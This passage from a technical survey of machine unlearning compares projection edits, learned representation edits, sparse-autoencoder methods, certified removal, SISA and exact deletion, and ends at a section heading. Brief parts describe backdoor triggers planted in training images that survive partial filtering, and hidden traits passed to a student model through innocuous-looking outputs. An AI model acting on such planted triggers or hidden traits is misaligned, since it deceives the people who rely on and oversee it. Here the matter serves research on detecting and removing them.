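Their theorem limits what a least-squares probe can find at that layer. Let π be the forget set's share of the inputs, and g the gap between the two groups' rescaled averages that remains after the edit. The probe's R², the fraction of the variation in Z that it explains, satisfies

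R² ≤ t / (1 + t), where t = π‖g‖².

If the forget set is a tenth of the data and the remaining gap has length 1, R² is at most 0.09. If the edit removes the gap completely, R² is 0, as with LEACE. The theorem requires the exact covariance of the retained data. In most of their experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues add a small constant to this covariance for numerical stability, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover those edits.

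They tested the exact version on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 that had to forget the cats in CIFAR-10. Removing one direction reduced R² from 0.81 to 0.12, within the bound of 0.25, and removing eight reduced it to 0.03. On images that the probe had not trained on, R² was 0.68 for the original model and 0.39 for retrained models. Removing even one direction lowered it to 0.09, so the edit removed much more than retraining did.

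A new readout recognised 85% of the cats from the original activations, 66% from a retrained model's, and none after an edit that removed 128 directions. The zero is partly due to Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitting the readout by least squares, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the activations contain no linear information about cats, the fitted score for "cat" is close to 0.099, the share of cats in the data, for every image. The ten scores sum to about 1, so another class nearly always scores higher. A readout trained with the usual classification loss does not have this limitation.

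The guarantee holds only at the edited layer. The edit leaves earlier layers unchanged, and in later layers a nonlinear function can turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The forgotten inputs become (3, 3) and (0, 0), with an average of 1.5 in each position, and the others become (1, 1) and (0, 0), with an average of 0.5, so a linear probe works again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed this in a small network that had to forget the digit 3, where R² was 0.014 at the edited layer and 0.46 at the next, still below the retrained models' average of 0.73.

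The edit also removes directions that differ between forgotten and retained examples, but there is no systematic difference to find when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. Both groups come from the same distribution and the original model trained on both, so training affects their activations in the same way at the group level. Any differences the edit finds are therefore due to chance in which examples were sampled.

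Measurements on ResNet-18 are consistent with this. For random forget sets of 100 to 5,000 images, the top eight directions had an overlap of 0.014 to 0.018 with those for an equally large retained set. Identical directions would have an overlap of 1, and random ones are expected to have 0.016. With 5,000 images, most of the edit's apparent benefit came from lower confidence on all images. The edit reduced a measure of how much the forgotten images stand out, compared with a retrained model, from 0.69 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, but removing directions computed from retained images also reduced it, to 0.56. The edit lowered test accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points for the two larger forget sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend exact deletion for such requests.

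### POUR and DAMP

In POUR, Le and colleagues apply a projection to the last hidden layer and justify it by neural collapse, in which the readout vectors line up with evenly spread class means. To forget class u, they remove the direction of its readout vector:

P = I − w_u w_uᵀ / ‖w_u‖².

With three classes, the means could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Forgetting the first class removes the first coordinate, so the means become (0, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). The two retained means now point in opposite directions, which is the widest possible separation for two classes. With C classes, the projection lowers the cosine between any two retained means from −1/(C−1) to −1/(C−2), the value for C − 1 classes separated as widely as possible.

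Le and colleagues call the projection optimal, assuming complete neural collapse, classes of equal size, and activations that spread evenly in all directions around their class mean. They mean that, as this spread becomes small, the projected model classifies the retained classes as well as any model could, and the means of those classes match an ideal retrained model's up to rotation and scale.

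POUR gathers the activations of all forgotten images at zero, whereas retraining would scatter them among similar classes, so the argument does not show that the two methods give the same result. The mean activations of the retained classes also average to zero, so POUR meets the LEACE condition, and a linear probe cannot distinguish forgotten images from retained ones. But only the forgotten images have activations near zero, so the length of the activation vector still identifies them.

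Even a linear readout can then recover the class if it has one score for each class. In the example, suppose the forgotten class has a constant score of 0.4, and the two retained classes have scores equal to the second coordinate and its negative. At (0, 0) the scores are 0.4, 0 and 0, so the forgotten class scores highest, while at (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87) the correct retained class does. Perfect neural collapse would therefore make the forgotten class easy to restore.

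POUR has two versions. POUR-P applies the projection P after the last hidden layer and changes nothing before it. Because the readout W is linear, W(Pz) = (WP)z, so POUR-P has the same outputs as a model with the original activations z and the readout WP. POUR-D trains the earlier layers to match the projected activations by minimising ‖h_s(x) − P h_o(x)‖² over the forget set, where h_s is the network in training and h_o is the original.

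On one class of CIFAR-10, POUR-P reduced accuracy from 95% to 0% and left the other classes at 95%. POUR-D reached 0.4% on the forgotten class and 92.9% on the others. The retained classes lost more accuracy on harder tasks. POUR-D lowered their accuracy from 77.7% to 73.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 87.5% to 81.1% on a set of tissue images. In a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, removing "dog" with POUR reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions for the other categories from 77.8% to 71.5%. Removing "bicycle" lowered it by only 1.4 points. Dogs may share more of their features with other categories, such as cats and horses.

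In Le and colleagues' own measurements, the model was also still far from a retrained one after POUR-D. Its CKA with the retrained model on the forgotten class was 0.26 before unlearning and 0.31 afterwards. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which POUR-D does not use, reached 0.63.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, propose DAMP, which also projects out directions in a single pass without gradient training. It computes a prototype for each class by averaging the class's activations, then removes what is specific to the forgotten class's prototype. The strength of the projection depends on probe results. Hatami and colleagues report that DAMP came closer to retraining than several earlier methods and left less of the forgotten class's structure in deep layers. They leave classes with more complex geometry to future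 work. Such classes are a weakness of the approach because the average of a class that forms several clusters may be far from all of them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared a simplified DAMP, LEACE and their own edit on the network that had to forget the digit 3. They applied each edit to the input of the last hidden layer and took the measurements at that layer's output.

| Model | New readout, accuracy on digit 3 | R² of a linear probe |
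|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 0.84 |
| Retrained, range of five | 94% to 96% | 0.66 to 0.75 |
| Projection edit | 88.1% | 0.46 |
| LEACE | 79.4% | 0.40 |
| Simplified DAMP | 80.8% | 0.38 |

All three edits removed more than retraining did. The full DAMP adjusts its strength and might do better. However, adjusting an edit to match retraining on one measure doesn't guarantee a match on another. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the number of directions so that the new readout would match the retrained models, the readout reached 96.6%, but R² was 0.57, still below the retrained models' range.

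### Representation Unlearning

*Representation Unlearning*, by Almudévar and Ortega, learns the edit instead of deriving it from averages. It inserts a transformation f between the last hidden layer and the readout. For retained activations z_r, forgotten activations z_f and activations z from the whole training set, the loss is

L = ½ E‖f(z_r) − z_r‖² + (β/2) E‖f(z_f) − z‖².

With the default β of 0.001, retained activations should barely change. The forgetting term, averaged over z, equals ½‖f(z_f) − z̄‖² plus a constant, where z̄ is the average of all the activations. The term therefore pulls every forgotten image towards the same point, z̄.

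Almudévar and Ortega derive this loss from an information bottleneck, a principle for keeping some information while discarding the rest. For the retained data, they want to minimise I(Z′; Z | X_r), where Z′ is the transformed activation and X_r the input. But the input determines Z in their model, so this quantity is zero for every transformation, including one that sends all images to the same point. The squared distance in the loss protects the retained data instead. For the forget set, they want I(Z′; X_f) to be zero, so that Z′ does not reveal which forgotten image the network received, but Z′ could still reveal that the image belongs to the forget set.

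The layers before f do not change. The paper acknowledges that the raw activations still encode the forget set and that the method protects only against someone without access to the model's internals. In the standard version f is linear, so, as with POUR-P, one could merge it with the readout. By the definitions used here, the method is suppression, not deletion. Another version needs no retained data; it uses the readout vectors in place of the class means, and its f is a small nonlinear network.

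The table shows the accuracy on test images after class unlearning. The forget set was one class of CIFAR-10, five of CIFAR-100 or ten of Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Retained, original | Retained, standard | Retained, without retained data | Forgotten, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.7% | 58.7% | 51.6% | 0.6% |

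On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard version was 233 times as fast as retraining. The activations lost some general usefulness, since the method scored about four points below the original model in the flower test by Dolgova and colleagues.

Representation Unlearning was less successful when the forget set was a random tenth of the images. On CIFAR-10, a membership attack was right 58.0% of the time on the original model, 57.7% after unlearning, and 54.2% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right 70.9% of the time after unlearning, slightly worse than the original model's 70.5%, and 68.7% after retraining. The method closed more than half the gap between the original and retrained models only on Tiny-ImageNet. A linear map can do little if no direction separates the forgotten images from the retained ones, as in the tests of the projection edit.

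### When features share a direction

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that the geometry of the activations sometimes makes damage to other abilities unavoidable. The paper studies a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each usually absent, and the hidden layer has only four activations, so the features have to share directions. In the clearest case, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis. A hidden state then contains only the difference between them, so removing the axis to forget B also removes A.

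In 30 such models, removing B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044. Both edits reduced detection of B to chance. Changing only the readout did the same and left the error on A at 0.020, but the hidden state still contained B.

Samanta and colleagues also calculate the cost when the two directions overlap only partly. If ρ is the cosine between them, an ordinary projection that removes B leaves only 1 − ρ² of A's squared length. A slanted linear map can keep A fully intact while removing B, but it must then stretch some activation vectors by at least

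1 / √(1 − ρ²).

The factor is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. No linear map can do it when ρ is 1 or −1.

Samanta and colleagues set the directions by hand in these models, so they trained another 1,200 to see whether networks learn such arrangements in training. A and B were nearly opposite in 13 of 240 models when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when the training data made them least likely to occur together. The data also changed how often each feature occurred, which could explain part of the increase. Still, it makes sense for two features that rarely occur together to share an axis.

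### Sparse autoencoders

A nonlinear edit can separate two features that point in opposite directions if only one of them is present at a time. Suppose feature A points along v and feature B along −v. Then max(0, v · h) detects A in the activations h, and max(0, −v · h) detects B, so an edit can remove B and leave A unchanged.

Sparse autoencoders learn large sets of such detectors from a model's activations. They compute

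a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec,

where σ sets most entries of a to zero. Training minimises ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖a‖₁, which rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. The hope is that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable topic, and that its column in W_dec gives the direction it adds to the activations.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) finds the features associated with a target by running a target corpus and a harmless one from the same field through the model. It counts the tokens that activate each feature in each corpus and selects the features whose count in the target corpus exceeds their count in the harmless one by the most. It then keeps only those whose total activation is also much higher on the target corpus. The features' automatic labels are not always reliable. For example, one selected feature in Gemma 2 2B had a label about flowers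 but also responded to text about viral replication.

Several earlier methods clamp selected features to large negative values while the model runs. If dᵢ is the column of W_dec for feature i, replacing the feature's activation aᵢ with c shifts the model's activations by (c − aᵢ)dᵢ. Setting c to zero would remove the feature's contribution, but a large negative c pushes the activations to values they would not normally take, which is closer to misdirection than to deletion.

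CRISP changes the model's weights by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction added to the weight matrices. The training uses three losses. The first lowers the selected features' activations on the target corpus. The other two keep the hidden states close to the original model's on the harmless corpus and on a few sentences near the target topic. The results below are for unlearning hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B.

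| Measure | Original | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 68.3% | 34.5% | 30.9% |
| School and college biology | 76.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| MMLU | 61.2% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| Fluency on related topics (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

CRISP did less damage than RMU, although the model's text was clearly less fluent after CRISP than before. In Gemma 2 2B, RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology slightly further, to 27.8% compared with 29.7% for CRISP, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by 6.5 points, while CRISP lowered it by less than one. The methods differed less in computer security.

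These tests all measure outputs, and knowledge could remain in the activations even when CRISP's loss is low. The autoencoder stays fixed during training, so the model only has to keep the autoencoder's existing features inactive. Suppose a feature is active when w · h is above 1, and w · h is originally 5 for hazardous text and 0 for other text. If training reduces the 5 to 0.9, the feature is inactive and its loss is zero, but a new probe can still distinguish 0.9 from 0. The content could also move to directions that the autoencoder does not represent. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist and that CRISP does not guarantee removal.

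### Run-time and permanent edits

POUR-P, Representation Unlearning and clamping change a model's activations each time it runs and leave its original weights intact. Anyone who has the weights can skip the added step and get the original model back. These methods can protect a model that users reach only through a company's servers, if the company applies them every time, but they are of little use once the weights are public.

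A developer can make a linear edit permanent by multiplying it into the weights of the next layer, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues do. The model's later computations are the same as when the edit is applied separately. Users can no longer simply leave out the edit, but the activations entering the edited layer are unchanged, so a new readout attached there would find everything it could find before. POUR-D and CRISP go further and change how the network computes its activations. An adapter like CRISP's has to be merged into the weights before release, or a user could simply detach it.

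Making a run-time edit permanent can also change what it does. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) find a direction d that distinguishes activations on questions about a person from random noise. While the model runs, they replace the activation h with h + α(h · d)d, which removes the direction when α is −1. They then collect the resulting refusals and train an adapter to prefer them to the model's factual answers. The training losses depend on the model's outputs and on how much important weights change, but none requires d to be removed from the activations. The adapted model could therefore learn to refuse while its hidden layers still contain the knowledge.

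Mahmood and colleagues classify the result as "true erasure" when the model rarely names the person and gives the name little probability in the first steps of its answer. Both conditions concern outputs. Standard models with 3, 7 and 8 billion weights passed. A Llama model with 3 billion weights never named the person but still gave the name too much probability. Two reasoning models of the same size still named the person in 7% and 13% of their answers.

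## Retraining, exact deletion and certified removal

A projection edit can guarantee that linear probes recover little information at one layer, whereas a guarantee about the weights covers every layer and every kind of probe.

### From weights to activations

Certified removal borrows its measure of closeness from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a published result reveals about the people in a dataset. Let Θᵤ be the weights after unlearning, and Θᵣ the weights from a reference procedure that never uses the forget set. Both are random. They are (ε, δ)-close if, for every set S of possible weights,

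Pr[Θᵤ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[Θᵣ ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with Θᵤ and Θᵣ exchanged. If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical and the deletion is exact.

Now fix an input x and a layer l. Take any set A of activation vectors, and let S contain all the weights that give x activations in A. The activations lie in A exactly when the weights lie in S, so

Pr[hₗ(x; Θᵤ) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε Pr[hₗ(x; Θᵣ) ∈ A] + δ.

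This is the post-processing rule of differential privacy. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses it to test certified methods. The same argument applies to all layers and any number of inputs together, including the forgotten photographs, and to anything computed from the activations, such as the accuracy of a new probe.

Suppose a new probe recognises the forgotten class more than 90% of the time in 2% of reference models. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it can do so in at most 2.718 × 0.02 + 0.00001, or 5.4%, of unlearned models. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 2.2%. With ε = 10 the formula gives far more than 100%, so there is no limit. ε also limits how well an observer can tell the two kinds of model apart. If the observer receives one model, equally likely to be unlearned or reference, and δ is negligible, they can guess which it is correctly at most e^ε/(1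 + e^ε) of the time. This is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10.

The guarantee compares distributions, so a particular unlearned model may not resemble a particular retrained one. It also requires randomness in both unlearning and retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a developer adds noise to the unlearned model but compares it with a deterministic retrained model, the guarantee can't hold for any δ below 1, because the noisy weights almost never equal the fixed ones.

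*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows the reference to be any procedure that has no access to the forget set, not only ordinary retraining. In the paper's own method, the reference is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy unlearning steps. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, although the model's activations would be useless.

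As noted earlier, the certificate must also include the weights that produce the activations, and not only those of the readout.

### Retraining and SISA

Full retraining is exact if it repeats every step that used the data, including the choice of settings on a validation set. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce its cost with SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

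1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, train on a first slice of the data and save the weights, then add a second slice and continue, and so on.
4. For a new input, run all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

To delete an example, the developer returns to the weights saved before its slice arrived and retrains that one model from there.

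Suppose 50,000 images are split into 10 shards of 5 slices, with 1,000 images per slice. If training time is proportional to the number of images, retraining one shard takes a tenth as long as full retraining. Each shard is trained in five stages, which use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 images, or 15,000 in total. Deleting an image means repeating the stage that first used its slice and every later stage. This takes 11,000 images on average over the five slices, so an average deletion takes 11/15 of the time needed to retrain a shard, or 7.3% of the time for full retraining. Most of the saving comes from sharding, since slicing reduces the average retraining time by less than a third, however many slices there are.

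*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that SISA's speed advantage shrinks quickly when deletion requests arrive together. With 10 shards, 10 random deletions would affect 6.5 shards on average, and 50 would affect nearly all of them. In the original experiments, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch on a simple dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on complex tasks such as ImageNet.

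SISA doesn't need a convex loss, so it works for deep networks. Nine of the ten networks in the example never depended on the deleted image, and the tenth is retrained without it, so a probe of any hidden layer detects only what it would have detected if SISA had never used the image. The comparison is still with a SISA ensemble, though, in which each network learns from a tenth of the data. Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023) observe in *SAFE* that adding shards reduces the compute needed for forgetting but increases the compute needed for inference, since every network has to process every input.

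The guarantee can also fail if people choose what to delete after looking at the published model, because the deletion procedure reuses random choices that may be visible in that model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) describes SISA as exact only against requests that do not adapt to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a model built around 6 centres drawn at random from 60 training points. If someone sees the centres and asks for the deletion of 6 other points, the procedure keeps all 6 centres, whereas retraining would draw new ones and keep an average of 0.67 of the original centres. Gupta and colleagues extend the guarantee to adaptive requests if each shard is drawn independently of the others.

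### Certified removal for convex models

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, avoid retraining by calculating approximately where it would end. Their main method is for linear models with a strongly convex loss. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and training finds that point, w*. Deleting an example changes the bowl. One Newton step then jumps to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation:

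w⁻ = w* − H⁻¹ ∇L_R(w*).

∇L_R is the gradient of the loss on the retain set, and H is its matrix of second derivatives, both at w*.

In one dimension, for example, the loss ½Σ(w − xᵢ)² for the numbers 1, 2 and 6 is smallest at their average, w* = 3. After 6 is deleted, the gradient at 3 is (3 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 3 and the second derivative is 2, so the Newton step gives w⁻ = 3 − 3/2 = 1.5. This is exactly the average of 1 and 2, because the loss is quadratic. With other losses, such as the logistic loss, the step slightly misses the new minimum and leaves a small gradient, whose direction could reveal something about the deleted example.

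Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random term b · w to the loss during the original training, which shifts the minimum by an unpredictable amount. If β is an upper bound on the length of the leftover gradient, they draw each entry of b from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = β √(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / ε.

The errors of successive deletions add up. Once their total exceeds the β that the noise can hide, the developer must retrain.

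Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this on a readout for CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁴ and σ = 6.87, which allow a total error of 1.57. After 1,000 deletions the error bound had reached at most 81% of that limit, so no retraining was necessary. The model's accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 96.2% for an exact method without noise. However, the guarantee applies separately to each of the readout's ten classifiers, one per class. The simplest rule for combining the guarantees gives ε = 10 for the whole model, which is almost no protection.

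The proof depends on convexity, but a deep network's loss has many minima, and H may not have an inverse. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common fix, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to H. This makes the step well defined, but is not enough to show that the step ends near a retrained model.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured what can happen when the condition fails by applying a Newton-type method, certified for convex losses, to a small CIFAR-100 network. They then tried to tell from the unlearned network which images it had once been trained on. For random images, they could rule out every ε up to 142.5 with 95% confidence, and at that value e^ε has 62 digits. The method did worse than fine-tuning on the retain set, for which the corresponding value was 81.5. Two methods whose proofs don't require convexity gave values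 close to 0, but this is only weak support for them, because one still gave about 0 when its settings allowed an ε of 100,000.

### Certified removal for deep networks

Koloskova and colleagues proved a certificate that makes no assumptions about the loss. Their noisy fine-tuning first shrinks the original weights, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀. It then repeats the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γ(clip(gₜ, C₁) + λwₜ) + ξₜ₊₁,

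where gₜ is the gradient on the retain set, clip shortens it to a length of at most C₁, γ is the learning rate, λ controls how fast the weights decay, and ξ is normally distributed noise. After the initial shrinking, the original and retrained weights are at most 2C₀ apart. Each step can add only a limited amount to this gap, while weight decay narrows it and the noise blurs it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set follows. It never uses the forget set, so by the post-processing rule it preserves the guarantee.

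They tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on a random tenth of CIFAR-10. A network of 20,000 weights reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. They also froze a ResNet-18 trained on public data and unlearned only a three-layer readout. On CIFAR-100, this took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the whole model in this case because the frozen part was not trained on the private data.

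These savings are small because a certified procedure that is quick and accurate would also train a network quickly from scratch, so retraining could use it too. Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the certificate holds for any two starting points, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the original model misses a target accuracy 10% of the time, then with ε = 1 it misses that target at most 27% of the time from random weights.

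In one published CIFAR-10 run, weight decay halves the weights at every noisy step, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of the original weights is left. Anything else that survives from the original network must come through the clipped gradients. Koloskova and colleagues take the network's fast recovery as a sign that it keeps useful information, but a randomly initialized network might learn almost as fast. The activations in such a run probably satisfy the guarantee because the noise erases nearly everything in them before the network learns again from the retain set.

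Larger networks lose more accuracy, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Dolgova and Stich found that noisy fine-tuning reduced a small image transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it. Their method divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. It also replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. When the forget set was one class of CIFAR-10, their method reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

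Dolgova and Stich use ten pairs of training runs, with and without the deleted data, to estimate the distance. The drawback is that their certificate holds only if the real distance is no larger than the estimate. Ten pairs can't establish that with much confidence. Even if the estimate is the largest of the ten distances, an eleventh pair has a one in eleven chance of exceeding it, which is far larger than the δ of one in 100,000 in these experiments.

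Another approach adjusts the noise to each example's influence, which is usually smaller than the worst case. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) does this for models trained with noise, but gives a full certificate only for ridge regression, a linear method, and tests it on a readout over frozen features. The paper leaves deep networks as an open problem.

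### Subtracting data from stored sums

Exact deletion can be cheap if a model depends on its training data only through sums. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build image classifiers with this property, which they call written networks. A fixed function φ turns each image into a list of features. In the main version it consists of 544 hand-designed filters for edges and colours, followed by pooling and a random projection to 1,024 numbers, all fixed before any image is seen. A linear readout W then maps the features to class scores by ridge regression:

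G = Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, B = Σ φ(x)yᵀ, W = (G + λI)⁻¹B,

where y marks the correct class and λ limits the size of the weights.

To delete an image, the method subtracts its terms from G and B and solves for W again. Suppose there is one feature, λ = 1, and three examples with (φ, y) equal to (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 0). Then G = 6, B = 3 and W = 3/7. Deleting (2, 1) leaves G = 2 and B = 1, so W = 1/3, exactly the value obtained by training on the other two examples alone.

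This much was known. The new part concerns discrete choices, which a small change in W can flip. The full procedure picks λ by its score on validation images, and then improves the readout by self-training: it labels 44,000 unlabelled images with the current model's answers, refits, and repeats this three times. A single flipped label changes the next round of fitting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a deletion changes the readout by Δ, a choice can flip only if

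(highest score − second-highest score) / ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

The method therefore rechecks only images with a lead this small. For example, if ‖Δ‖ is 0.01, any image with a lead above 0.0142 keeps its label.

The result matched a complete rerun, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Most of the speedup came from storing the sums. The rechecking rule helped mainly when the deleted image was unlabelled, and in one test those deletions took 20 milliseconds instead of 177. On the datasets with 100 or 200 classes, where many leads are small, deleting a labelled image was only about three times as fast as a rerun.

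With the hand-written features, the guarantee covers every weight, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 49%, and self-training lowered it to 45.5%. With features from DINOv2, a public image network, accuracy was 98%, but the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the readout, not the photographs that DINOv2 was trained on. In both versions, deletion leaves the hidden activations unchanged because the network never learned them from the user's data, which is also why the fully covered version is so inaccurate.

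Overlooking even one number computed from the training data can break the guarantee. In their first runs, Bhattacharjee and colleagues scaled the hand-written features by a constant computed from 2,000 training images. Deleting one of those images should have changed the constant, so the results were exact only if the constant stayed fixed. They then repeated the main tests with a constant computed from random noise, and the results again matched every time.

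### Backbones, checkpoints and saved activations

Many developers freeze a large pretrained network as a backbone and train a small readout on top. If the backbone was never trained on the forget set, retraining the readout without that set is exact deletion for the whole model. Otherwise, the backbone's activations can still carry the forget set's influence, because retraining the readout doesn't change them and a rigorous proof of deletion for the readout doesn't cover them.

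Stored copies outside the network raise a similar problem. Every checkpoint SISA saves after a deleted image entered training still depends on that image, so the developer has to destroy those checkpoints as well as replace the final model. The written networks store up to 1.14 GB of features for individual validation and unlabelled images, and a deletion must also remove the person's entries there.

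Developers also save activations, such as embeddings of documents in a search index or the hidden states that a language model stores to avoid processing a prompt again. An embedding of the deleted record is a copy of it in another form. Embeddings of *other* records can also carry its influence, because the old weights produced them. The post-processing rule covers whatever the new weights compute, but not an index filled by the old ones, and a readout trained on that index would carry the old influence into a new model. A developer therefore has to delete the person's entries and recompute everyone else's with the new model.

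Summaries are harder to trace, since one summary can draw on many records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents that keep information between tasks, describes deletion requests that only partly propagate and deleted records that survive in derived stores. An agent can then put the information back into a clean model's activations by retrieving an old summary and adding it to the prompt. To prevent this, the system has to record which sources each summary came from.

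### What a comparison of two models reveals

Exact deletion makes the new model equivalent to one that never used the deleted record. It does not hide the fact that someone asked for a deletion, and an observer with both the old and the new model can sometimes find out who. In a written network, deleting one example with features φ and target y changes the readout by

W′ − W = (G′ + λI)⁻¹ φ (φᵀW − yᵀ),

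where G′ is the sum after the deletion. The change is a product that contains φ itself, so it points to the deleted example.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this leak on 256 readouts that overfitted their training data, deleting a random tenth of the data from each. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that wasn't deleted. Chance is 0.5. With only the new model, the attack did no better than chance, as it would against a retrained model. With both the old and new models, the AUC was 0.953 for batches of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for single deletions. For batches on other backbones and datasets, it ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. The attacker needs a list of candidate records to test, but a company's former employee or a rival who knows its customers might have one.

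Publishing only the predicted labels reduced the AUC to about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on CIFAR-100, although a stronger attack might do better. The definition of certified removal does not address this problem, because its inequality covers only the new model. Training with differential privacy from the start can protect against both kinds of observer, but covering a large forget set requires much more noise. In the CIFAR-100 test by Koloskova and colleagues, models trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with ε = 50.

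### Cheaper substitutes and weaker claims

For hazardous knowledge, a developer can filter the data before pretraining instead of removing its influence afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without the text they had filtered out as related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and left their other capabilities about the same. The models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

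A model trained on filtered data is equivalent to one retrained without the documents the filter removed, so its activations automatically meet the strictest standard for those documents. There is no guarantee for the documents the filter missed, and a small number of them can be enough to teach the model the same thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a visual trigger to some training images and giving them a wrong label. The attacker had altered 1% of CIFAR-10, and the defender knew about only a tenth of the altered images. Retraining from scratch without that tenth left the attack's success rate between 76% and 100%, depending on the trigger, practically the same as before. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't be used for a deletion request that arrives later.

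Distillation trains a fresh network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppress the unwanted knowledge in the teacher's outputs, then train the student on those outputs. The student never receives the teacher's activations, so its weights depend on the forget set only through the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. It therefore can't contain more of the forget set's influence than those outputs do, and anything present only in the teacher's hidden layers is lost.

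The outputs themselves may still carry traces, since a student usually learns from the probabilities of all tokens, not only the most likely one. Such traces can be hard to notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the preference too, although nothing in them referred to owls. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models.

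A student with new random weights should therefore be fairly safe from this effect. The objection is stronger against a version of the method by Lee and colleagues that needs less compute. It only partly overwrites the teacher's weights with noise before distilling, so the student shares some of its starting point with the teacher. More noise brings the student closer to a fresh network, but distillation then takes more compute. Neither version has a certificate that compares the student's weights with a retrained model's.

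A third option is to design the network so that different data use different parts of it. In *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2025) place a table of key-value pairs between a frozen backbone and the output. For each image, the network finds the keys closest to the backbone's activations and averages the corresponding values to get its answer. Training changes only the values. To make the network forget a class, they run images of that class through it, record which pairs the images select, and block those pairs. Later images of the class select other keys, whose values contain little information about it. This requires no retraining, and they report that the method forgot classes about as well as SCRUB on four datasets.

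Shah and colleagues' claim is about accuracy on the forgotten and retained classes, not equivalence to retraining. The backbone still produces the same activations, and they concede that it may retain information about the forget set. They also set the keys using the whole training set, including the forgotten class, before training any values, and blocking a key-value pair doesn't change the remaining keys. The remaining values may also be indirectly influenced by the forgotten class, because the network averaged them with the blocked values during training, and each adjusted to the others.

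## Relearning and restoration as tests of deletion

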